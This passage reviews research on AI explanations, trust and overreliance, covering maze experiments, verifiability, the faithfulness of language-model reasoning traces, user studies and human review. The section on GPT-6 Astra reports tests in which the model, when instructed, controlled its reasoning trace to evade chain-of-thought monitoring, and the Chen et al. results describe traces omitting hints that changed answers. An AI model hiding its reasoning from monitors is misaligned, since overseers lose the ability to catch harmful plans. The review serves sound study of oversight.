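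The experiments followed this pattern. Drawn paths reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no difference in small ones. In medium mazes, the estimated reduction was in between and could have been due to chance. Written directions were no better than the answer alone. Overreliance fell when the bonus rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

In a small exploratory study, the researchers drew the path in blue after it crossed a wall, so that the mistake stood out. None of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only about three, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several percent.

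V must include more than money, because most of the studies paid no bonus and people still used the drawn paths to catch mistakes, perhaps because they wanted to do well. Allowing for such motives makes the account hard to refute, since someone could explain almost any behaviour by assuming a suitable V. A final study of 76 people partly addressed this problem by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to them. It was worth more when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow.

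Trust enters the inequality through q. If the same participant believed that the AI was right 95% of the time, checking a drawn path in a large maze would gain her 2.5 cents and cost her 4, so she would accept the answer unchecked. An explanation can therefore encourage checking by lowering its cost, but also discourage it by raising trust. To isolate the cost of checking, Vasconcelos and colleagues kept influences on trust to a minimum, for instance by not stating the AI's accuracy. A commercial product might also raise trust, as the diet app did with sentences that contained almost no information.

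### Whether the user can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. If a trustworthy encyclopedia article says that Einstein was born in Ulm, highlighting that sentence is enough to verify his birthplace. But highlighting a sentence that praises a film's special effects is not enough to verify that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Both explanations highlight text, so the difference in usefulness can't come from the format.

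Mazes are unusual because a path is hard to find but easy to check. Fok and Weld compare this to colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous search, but anyone can check one by looking at each link once. In most tasks studied in research on explanations, answers can't be checked this easily. For example, a list of the facts that influenced a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend describes how the model reached its answer, but nobody can use it to verify the prediction.

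An explanation can still expose a mistake, as when a lung cancer detector highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because models often make bad predictions for believable reasons. A silly reason doesn't prove the answer wrong either, so someone who rejects the answer because of it may be throwing away a right one, and at best has to start over.

They also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. Even if an AI invents a false account of how it found a path, the user can still check that the path leads to the exit. This argument does not apply to someone whose post a platform has removed, because she wants to know what triggered the removal.

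As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and people with AI help did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In the five results where the explanation allowed verification, people with AI help outperformed both. They also outperformed both in the other three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, without verifiable explanations, but they did as well when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

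The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld apparently judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. There were also only five successes. One was a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, which Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed among the studies without complementary performance.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual measure of overreliance. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI recommends approving both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By that measure, a loan officer who approves both has relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although she could not have known which borrower would default. For predictions about the future, part of what researchers count as overreliance is therefore bad luck. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the AI was likely to do better than the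 officer, given what she knew.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The cost-benefit and verifiability accounts overlap, because Fok and Weld accept that the effort of checking matters and expect that drawing 90% of a path would still help. The accounts differ more clearly when an explanation allows full verification but saves little work. In a small maze, a drawn path lets people check the exit as conclusively as it does in a large one, and written directions do too. If verifiability were enough, both explanations should have reduced overreliance in the maze studies, but neither did. Fok and Weld can reply that these explanations didn't reduce the effort of checking enough, but the cost-benefit account makes the same prediction.

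The cost-benefit and verifiability accounts also differ on how larger rewards would affect people who can't use an explanation to check the answer. Suppose researchers asked people to predict reoffending with help from an AI that listed the facts most important to its prediction, then increased the bonus for a right answer fiftyfold. On the cost-benefit account, people should put in more effort and accept fewer wrong predictions. On the verifiability account, the extra effort would reveal little about who will reoffend, so people would reject more right predictions along with the wrong ones. The maze studies can't show which account is right, because a careful participant could check every path.

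The apartment experiments are a problem for both accounts. Neither predicts that people would do worse when shown the model's workings, though it makes sense that the workings didn't help, since they did not reveal the true price. A warning about the apartment did help people correct the price, even though it explained nothing about the model.

### Why a correlation with trust is not enough

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found that people tended to trust a system more when it was more explainable. They call the correlation statistically significant but moderate. By a common rule of thumb, a moderate correlation is about 0.3, which would mean that explainability accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability contributes to trust but isn't the main influence on it.

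A correlation of this kind can't show whether explanations improve calibration, because it leaves out how reliable each system is. In the made-up example below, people rate their trust in a reliable system and an unreliable one from 1 to 7. Adding explanations raises average trust from 4 to 5 in every row:

| What explanations do | Trust in the reliable system | Trust in the unreliable system | Correlation between explanation and trust |
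|---|---|---|---|
| Raise trust only in the reliable system | 5 → 7 | 3 → 3 | 0.30 |
| Raise trust in both equally | 5 → 6 | 3 → 4 | 0.45 |
| Raise trust only in the unreliable system | 5 → 5 | 3 → 5 | 0.58 |

The correlation is highest in the last row, where people end up trusting both systems equally, and lowest in the first row, where explanations help people tell the systems apart. A higher correlation would therefore not mean that explanations were more helpful.

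For *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea online, asking each to rate an AI system of their own choice. Those who found their system more explainable tended to feel that they understood it, and those who felt they understood it tended to trust it. Those who trusted it tended to score higher on a measure called "trust calibration" and to say that they relied on the system more.

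But the calibration score came from asking users whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much will probably say yes. The strong link between trust and calibration in the survey (0.63, where 1 is the maximum) may mean only that people who trust the chatbot are confident in that trust, as Rehman acknowledges. The survey also measured everything at one time in a convenience sample, so it can't show that explanations caused any of the later steps.

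Even taken at face value, the survey's results suggest that explanations play a small role. Trust was more closely associated with how accurate people thought the system was than with how well they felt they understood it. Through the whole chain, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived explainability went with a rise of only 0.05 standard deviations in reliance. The survey did not record which kind of system each person had in mind, so people's trust could not be compared with the accuracy of the systems they used, which would have directly tested whether their trust was well calibrated.

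## Visible reasoning in language models

In most experiments on AI-assisted decisions, the explanations came from researchers or from separate software. A language model writes its own, usually in fluent prose and often when nobody has asked for one. A student who asks a chatbot a physics question may see any of three kinds of text besides the answer:

- a full reasoning trace, which the model writes before it answers
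- a summary of that trace
- an explanation that a model writes after the answer, to justify it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that, in May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not show the reasoning traces of their leading models, only what seemed to be summaries. Users of those models therefore couldn't compare what they read with what the model had written. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, showed the whole trace. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download, showed a separate commentary for the user, which the models may have written after the fact.

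### Why the text may not show how the model got its answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It chooses each token by running a calculation over all the text so far. Its reasoning trace becomes part of that text, so it can influence the answer, and models solve more problems when they write one. But nothing in this process makes the model write down everything that affected the answer. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached right answers after writing traces that made no sense to human readers.

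A summary may lose some of what the trace contained. An explanation written afterwards has an even weaker link to the answer, because the answer already exists. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) relied on this to prepare an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph for each.

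Faithfulness is also different from correctness. Suppose the student asks about a falling ball. If the trace uses the wrong formula and that formula produced the wrong answer, the trace is faithful, and she may be able to spot the mistake. If the trace uses the right formula but the model actually recalled the answer from its training data, the reasoning is sound but unfaithful. The model may then get a slightly different question wrong, even though the reasoning she read would still apply.

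Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of traces and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, a user would have read an argument for the answer that left out the hint's influence.

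These figures were measured on two models from early 2025 in an artificial situation. A model needs hardly any written reasoning to follow a hint, but it may have to do much of a hard calculation in the trace. Users therefore can't infer from the percentages how often a trace for an ordinary question is faithful.

Many users seem to assume that a language model's visible reasoning is faithful. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and nine treated its responses as at least a partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Some were persuaded by the step-by-step form of its answers to maths problems, others by its sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. One of them thought ChatGPT had been trained to give "answers that look like an explanation". The sample is too small to show how common either view is, but most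 of those who saw the responses as at least partly faithful knew less about the technology.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

AI companies also read traces to catch a model that is about to do something harmful. They call a model monitorable if its trace, or other evidence, lets them identify such behaviour. A trace doesn't have to be fully faithful for this, since it could leave out half of what influenced the model and still reveal a plan to break a rule.

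In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. Gizmodo quotes the safety report published with it, which found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". ("Chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace.)

Astra raised concern partly because it had become much better at controlling what it writes in its trace. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could change their reasoning on instruction. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some simulated attacks, Astra succeeded without writing any reasoning, and the record contained only its commands to software tools.

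These percentages measure what a model can do when told to, not how often its reasoning is unfaithful. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes an OpenAI report that a newer version was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. In November, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. They studied two indirect signs, both of which they call imperfect. Better initial training improved how well a model solves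 problems without writing a trace, and later training by trial and reward could increase how well it controls the trace it writes.

OpenAI is concerned about oversight, but the first sign also matters to ordinary users. The more a model can work out without writing anything down, the less of its reasoning a trace has to contain, and users who see only a summary of the trace have less information than OpenAI's own monitors. The user studies described below all used text from older models, so they don't show how people respond to traces like Astra's.

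### Whether reading the reasoning helps people judge the answer

A user may not care how the model reached its answer if the reasoning text helps her tell whether the answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested whether it helps, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who would understand the vocabulary but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a fixed payment.

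The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by another model. The last two groups read explanations that a different DeepSeek model had written afterwards. These gave one group only arguments that the answer was right, and the other group arguments both for and against it.

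| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The results table in Palod and colleagues' paper shows that people who saw reasoning traces accepted many more correct answers and no more incorrect ones. Traces and two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy, 60.4%, compared with about 53% for the answer alone. The table therefore doesn't support what the abstract says about traces, which is that they made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, as one-sided explanations did, and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

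Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each condition produced only 96 to 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a comparison between two conditions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7.3 points with two-sided arguments and rose by 3.8 points with one-sided arguments, both well within that margin. The result for traces is just as imprecise, and their true effect may be a rise or fall of up to 14 points.

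The results for right answers are slightly firmer. Acceptance rose by 14.6 points with traces and 13.6 with one-sided arguments, both just over the margin of 13. But each person judged four right answers, and some people accept answers more readily than others. If the correlation between one person's judgments were only 0.1, the margin would grow to nearly 15 points, more than either rise.

If the percentages in the table were exact, the better choice between traces and two-sided arguments would depend on how often the AI is right. The two tie here because the researchers made half of the answers wrong. Suppose instead that the AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table. Compared with people who saw traces, those who saw two-sided arguments would accept 7 fewer wrong answers but reject 66 more right ones. Two-sided arguments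 would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of a drug dose but probably not of a quiz. In practice, people who knew the AI was usually right would probably accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the groups that saw one. The lower rates with explanations seem at odds with the paper's title, but these differences could also be due to chance.

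After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, the highest share for any type of explanation, but only 56.5% of the full traces. Yet the one-sided arguments, which came from a model that had not produced the answers, had the weakest link to R1's reasoning.

People judged R1's answers more accurately when they called the trace unhelpful (66.7% correct) than when they called it helpful (55.8%). They also accepted fewer of the answers, 35.6% compared with 86.7%. A confusing trace may have helped them by showing that R1 was struggling. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

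### Whether people notice mistakes in the reasoning

People also ask chatbots moral questions, where, unlike with exam problems, they may have only the quality of the reasoning to judge the answer by. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice when that reasoning is faulty. They had GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, reason step by step about whether the behaviour in 400 everyday situations was acceptable. Each situation consisted of an image and a short text. They left some of the reasoning intact and introduced one kind of error into the rest, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

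Each of 800 online workers saw one case. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Planted error | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
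| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some people reported errors in reasoning that had none, so the percentages for flawed reasoning overstate how many people noticed the planted error. If 15.5% of people would say "yes" whatever they read, then only about 28% noticed a missing step and 63% a contradiction. Asking people directly about errors may also have made them look harder than they normally would when reading a chatbot's reply.

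In a study by Park and colleagues, people's trust was at least partly sensitive to the quality of the reasoning they read. Trust fell with every kind of error, by a full point for invented details, and even missing steps caused a statistically significant drop. These results qualify the claim in the study's abstract that users often equate trust with agreeing with the outcome, whatever the flaws in the reasoning, although trust and agreement were closely correlated (0.82).

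People who missed the error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning, while people who reported the error gave it 1.99. The researchers couldn't assign people to notice or miss an error, so part of this gap may exist because people who disliked a verdict had a reason to look for flaws. Still, an error can't lower people's trust if they don't notice it, and missing steps were the easiest errors to overlook. In 27.5% of cases with a missing step, people missed the error and also gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for contradictions or invented details.

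Missing steps were also the most common error when the researchers examined reasoning from six models in which they had planted no errors. Some of these gaps may be harmless, since people often leave out obvious steps. When someone writes that a man shouldn't have parked in the ambulance bay, few readers need to be told that ambulances might need it. A reader who accepts such reasoning may have filled in the missing step correctly rather than overlooked the gap.

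Checking the reasoning with a second model only partly solves the problem. The six models caught 30% to 68% of missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. When told specifically to look for missing steps, one model caught 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the error-free reasoning. So many false alarms might lead users to reject good answers or ignore the warnings.

### How length and tone affect confidence

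Long explanations can make a model seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, based on its explanation. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but did not show participants these figures.

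AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the standard explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their likely mistakes, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

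In a second set of experiments, 179 of the 301 participants saw answers that varied in length and wording. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons. In Lee and See's terms, the extra text raised trust without improving its resolution.

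People were least confident when the model said "I am not sure", more confident when it said "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it said "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its actual confidence. They selected the existing responses in which the two happened to match, rather than running a new experiment. For these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

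The decisions themselves did not improve. Participants had to answer difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly on subjects they knew little about. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person can act on that doubt, such as by looking up the answer or asking an expert. Participants could not do so, so the experiment may understate the benefit of honest wording in daily life.

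Park and colleagues also varied tone by adding words like "perhaps" or "without doubt" to the reasoning. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages apparently include cases without errors, since detection in the flawed reasoning alone would average about 58%. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also made real errors harder to notice.

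In Park and colleagues' study, trust was 2.70 with both the neutral and the confident tone, so a study that used only a trust questionnaire would have found no effect. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, by contrast, wording changed people's confidence a great deal. The results may differ because Steyvers and colleagues' participants read a direct statement of how sure the model was of one answer and then estimated whether that answer was right, while Park and colleagues' participants read a few scattered adverbs and rated the system in general.

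### Sources and contradictions

If a chatbot's reply includes a link, the user can judge the answer by its source as well as its prose. Kim and colleagues compared explanations and links in an experiment with 308 people, who answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. The researchers had prepared its explanations with ChatGPT and its sources with Perplexity, a search engine based on language models, in summer 2024.

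| What Theta provided with its answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks strange because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones, so people who saw only an answer agreed with the wrong ones more often.

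Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6, though the evidence for the smaller rise is weaker because its margin of error is about 6 points. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so people relied on the answers more selectively.

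Providing only sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers than providing both did, but also fewer right ones. At the rates in the table, sources alone lead to more correct answers only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. Most people would rarely use a chatbot that was wrong that often, but its accuracy may be that low on unusual questions.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. All of the sources were real and mostly accurate, yet people who opened them still usually answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong. Links to irrelevant or invented pages could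 be worse than no links if users trust an answer more just because it has them.

A few of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted them and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't introduced them deliberately, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

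Even so, about seven in ten people accepted an answer when the text below it contained evidence that it was wrong. In Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, 69% reported an error when the reasoning contained a contradiction. The two studies used very different tasks and instructions. Park and colleagues asked people whether there was an error, while Kim and colleagues only asked them to answer the question. People may be able to spot a contradiction but rarely look for one unless asked to.

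### Checking and challenging in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often people outside experiments ask a chatbot for proof or tell it that it is wrong. They used 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, all from before November 2025. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared online, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded.

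An exchange consisted of the chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 exchanges, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each of these users as accepting the answer and moving on, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

This figure could understate or overstate how critical people are. Someone who checked the answer elsewhere, found it was right and carried on would count as accepting it. People who stopped replying, perhaps because they had lost trust, are missing from the data. The study also didn't determine which answers were wrong, so it can't show whether people questioned those answers.

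The records also suggest that users seldom get the kind of help that worked in Kim and colleagues' experiment. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Biswas and Lin estimate that a third of the detected references were false positives, which still leaves about 16 answers that refer to an authority for every one that includes a web address. Some products also display sources outside the text of the answer, and the collections may not have preserved all of them, so the gap was probably smaller on users' screens than in the data.

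Visible reasoning had no consistent relationship with how people questioned an answer. In ShareChat, the ratio of challenges to checks was higher for answers with a recorded trace, while in WildChat it was lower. The two collections involve different models and users, and users may not have opened the recorded traces. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking relative to challenging, a difference of about 6%.

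The user's task seems to have mattered more than the answer's presentation. Biswas and Lin tried to predict whether a user would accept, check or challenge an answer. Features of the answer, such as links, hedges and traces, gave an average AUC of only 0.55. The conversation's topic, purpose and stage gave 0.59, which is still not much better than guessing. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations this sceptical made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help but only 5.2% of those that began with writing. This may be because users can quickly find out whether technical advice works but may never get such a clear test of writing help.

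## Keeping a human in the loop

Many organisations keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews, approves or can overrule what the AI decides. They do this because someone whose loan application is turned down or whose post is removed by an AI depends on somebody inside the organisation to question the decision, whereas people who read a chatbot's answer can question it themselves.

A human reviewer may reassure the people affected by an AI's decisions, correct the AI's mistakes, or both. A company can truthfully say that a human reviewed each case even if the reviewer approved every recommendation without reading it. Careful review will improve decisions, but it won't reassure anyone if the company never mentions it. Participants in Molina and Sundar's experiment trusted joint decisions by an AI and a human more, but they saw only a label and didn't know what the human had done.

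### Where the human comes in

An organisation can involve a person before a decision takes effect, afterwards for a sample of cases, or only when someone appeals. Each arrangement hides some of the AI's mistakes from the reviewer:

| Arrangement | What the human looks at | Mistakes the human doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI flags, a human decides | Every flagged case | Violations that the AI failed to flag |
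| The AI decides, a human reviews a sample | A small share of all cases | Almost every individual mistake |
| The AI decides, a human hears appeals | Cases where someone objected | Wrong decisions that nobody appealed |

A platform can also sort cases by the model's confidence. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) cites a design in which the model acts alone when its confidence is high enough and passes uncertain cases to moderators. This saves a lot of labour, but the model's high-confidence mistakes take effect without review.

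Even when a reviewer sees a mistake, she may not correct it. Without a label, a moderator would probably recognise that the woman who said she would kill her brother over her leftovers was joking. If the post arrives labelled "threat, 92% confidence", the moderator may remove it anyway. This is automation bias, which can also lead people to miss what the AI missed, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour because the detector marked nothing.

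A reviewer who accepts a wrong suggestion is not always showing automation bias, because they may have had no evidence against it, as with the loan officer who had two identical applications.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. Blackwell's commercial moderators have only seconds for each item. Suppose a moderator has a seven-hour shift and 400 flagged posts, 20 of them flagged wrongly. Reading the thread around a post takes three minutes, so she could check at most 140 and would have to approve the other 260 flags without reading the threads. If she picks the 140 at random, she can expect to find seven of the 20 mistakes.

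More time won't help a reviewer who lacks the information to disagree with the system. A moderator who sees one sentence without the conversation can't tell a threat from a family joke, and a loan officer who sees a credit score without the application can only agree or guess.

Reviewing a sample works better for measuring mistakes than for correcting them. If a platform removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are mistakes, a random sample of 400 removals will estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. But the reviewers will find only about 20 of the 50,000 wrongly removed posts. They may also miss a serious failure in a language that accounts for 1% of removals, because the sample would include only about four posts in that language.

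Appeals rely on the affected users to find the AI's mistakes. If an AI wrongly removes 100 posts and users appeal only 20 of the removals, the other 80 posts stay down even if the appeals team makes no errors. Few appeals don't show that the AI is accurate, since users may have given up or not understood the notice. But appeals let users add information the AI never had, such as that the user's brother had replied to the post with a laughing emoji.

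### How much human review reassures people

In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Clinical Research*, Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026) asked 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe how much they would trust clinical trial documents, such as summaries of results, depending on who wrote them.

| How the document came about | A lot of trust | Some trust | A little or none |
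|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it, no human reviewed it | 12.3% | 31.1% | 56.6% |
| AI wrote it, a human reviewed it | 33.4% | 41.3% | 25.3% |
| Humans wrote it without AI | 39.1% | 46.5% | 14.4% |

Adding human review raised the share of people with at least some trust from 43.4% to 74.7%, closing about three quarters of the gap with a document written entirely by people. That is a large effect for the words "human review", which could mean a line-by-line check against the trial data or a quick look for spelling mistakes.

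Fear of errors doesn't seem to fully explain this distrust. Two thirds of the respondents (66.9%) agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images". Given the answers to both questions, at least 238 of the 1,010 must have agreed with that statement but had little or no trust in a document that AI wrote alone. Some may have agreed without much thought, as people do in surveys. Others may want a person to answer for the document even if they expect no mistakes in it.

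Trust in the institution also mattered. Among people with a lot of trust in drug companies and universities, 26.1% had a lot of trust in unreviewed AI documents, compared with 3.3% of those with little or no trust in these institutions.

The survey was conducted in March 2024 but published in June 2026, and people may have become more used to AI-written text since it was conducted. Respondents read no documents. They rated all three descriptions one after another, which makes the difference between them hard to ignore. CISCRP, the nonprofit behind the survey, prepares documents like these for research sponsors, so it has an interest in the results. Human review probably still reassures some people, but they may react less strongly when a real document mentions it in small print.

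For *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2025) recruited 216 people in the United Kingdom in August 2023 for an experiment on decisions. Participants read 12 facts about each of 20 patients and judged whether the patient had cardiovascular disease. They also read 12 statistics from each of 20 football matches and judged whether the home team had won. Whenever a model disagreed with their first answer, they saw its advice and could switch. They earned 20 pence for each correct final answer.

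The model used only six of the 12 facts. About half of the participants could choose whether an algorithm, a human expert or both together would select those six. They chose both in 47.7% of cases, the expert in 32.1% and the algorithm in 20.2%. The other participants received one of the three options at random. The model and its six facts were actually the same for everyone, and only the description of who had selected the facts differed.

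The description made no significant difference to reliance. People switched to the model's answer in about 45% of disagreements, and being able to choose the method didn't change this either. They switched about 4 percentage points more often with the combined method than with the algorithm, with a plausible range from 3 points less to 10 points more. A modest effect is therefore possible, but it would be much smaller than the preference of more than two to one that people expressed when asked to choose.

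Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that people weigh the options carefully when asked for a preference but pay little attention to such details during the task. They also concede that the description may have been too weak a signal. The expert in this experiment helped build the model but reviewed none of its decisions, so the result applies to human oversight only by analogy.

The participants' switching was also poorly calibrated. In the medical task, they switched to the model's answer in 54% of disagreements, and the model was right in 53% of disagreements. In the football task, they switched in only 38%, although the model was right in 69%. Across both tasks, they ended up right in 47% of disagreements, but would have been right in 62% if they had always switched. They could see six facts that the model ignored, the sort of advantage a human reviewer is supposed to have, but this didn't help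 them choose when to overrule it. However, nobody had told them how accurate the model was or whether their answers were right.

### Whether the human improves the decisions

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on this question. It combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. This gave 370 effect sizes, each a difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

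| Humans and AI together, compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of humans or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where humans were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether combining them helps therefore depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. The first row applies to a hospital that would never let an AI diagnose alone, and the last row applies to a company that already has an accurate AI and is thinking of adding a reviewer.

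The reversal between the bottom two rows is the most useful result here. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks from the same research team, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

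With the hotel reviews, people made the AI's results four points worse. With the birds, the same AI and similar people did far better together than either did alone. Both tasks left room for improvement, because if people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People seem to have known when to trust themselves about birds, but not about hotel reviews. The researchers explain this by saying that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

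Explanations, confidence scores and participants' expertise made no significant difference in this analysis, but the type of task did. Decisions between fixed options, which moderation, lending and diagnosis mostly involve, showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain of 0.19, but that gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 effect sizes.

Results varied greatly between experiments, and nearly all of that variation reflects real differences between them, so a particular hospital or platform can learn little about its own case from either average. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people, which would make the gain of 0.64 too high, but no such signs for the loss. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned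 people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Berger and colleagues have since re-analysed the same studies and attribute part of the loss to designs that gave people no chance to learn from their results.

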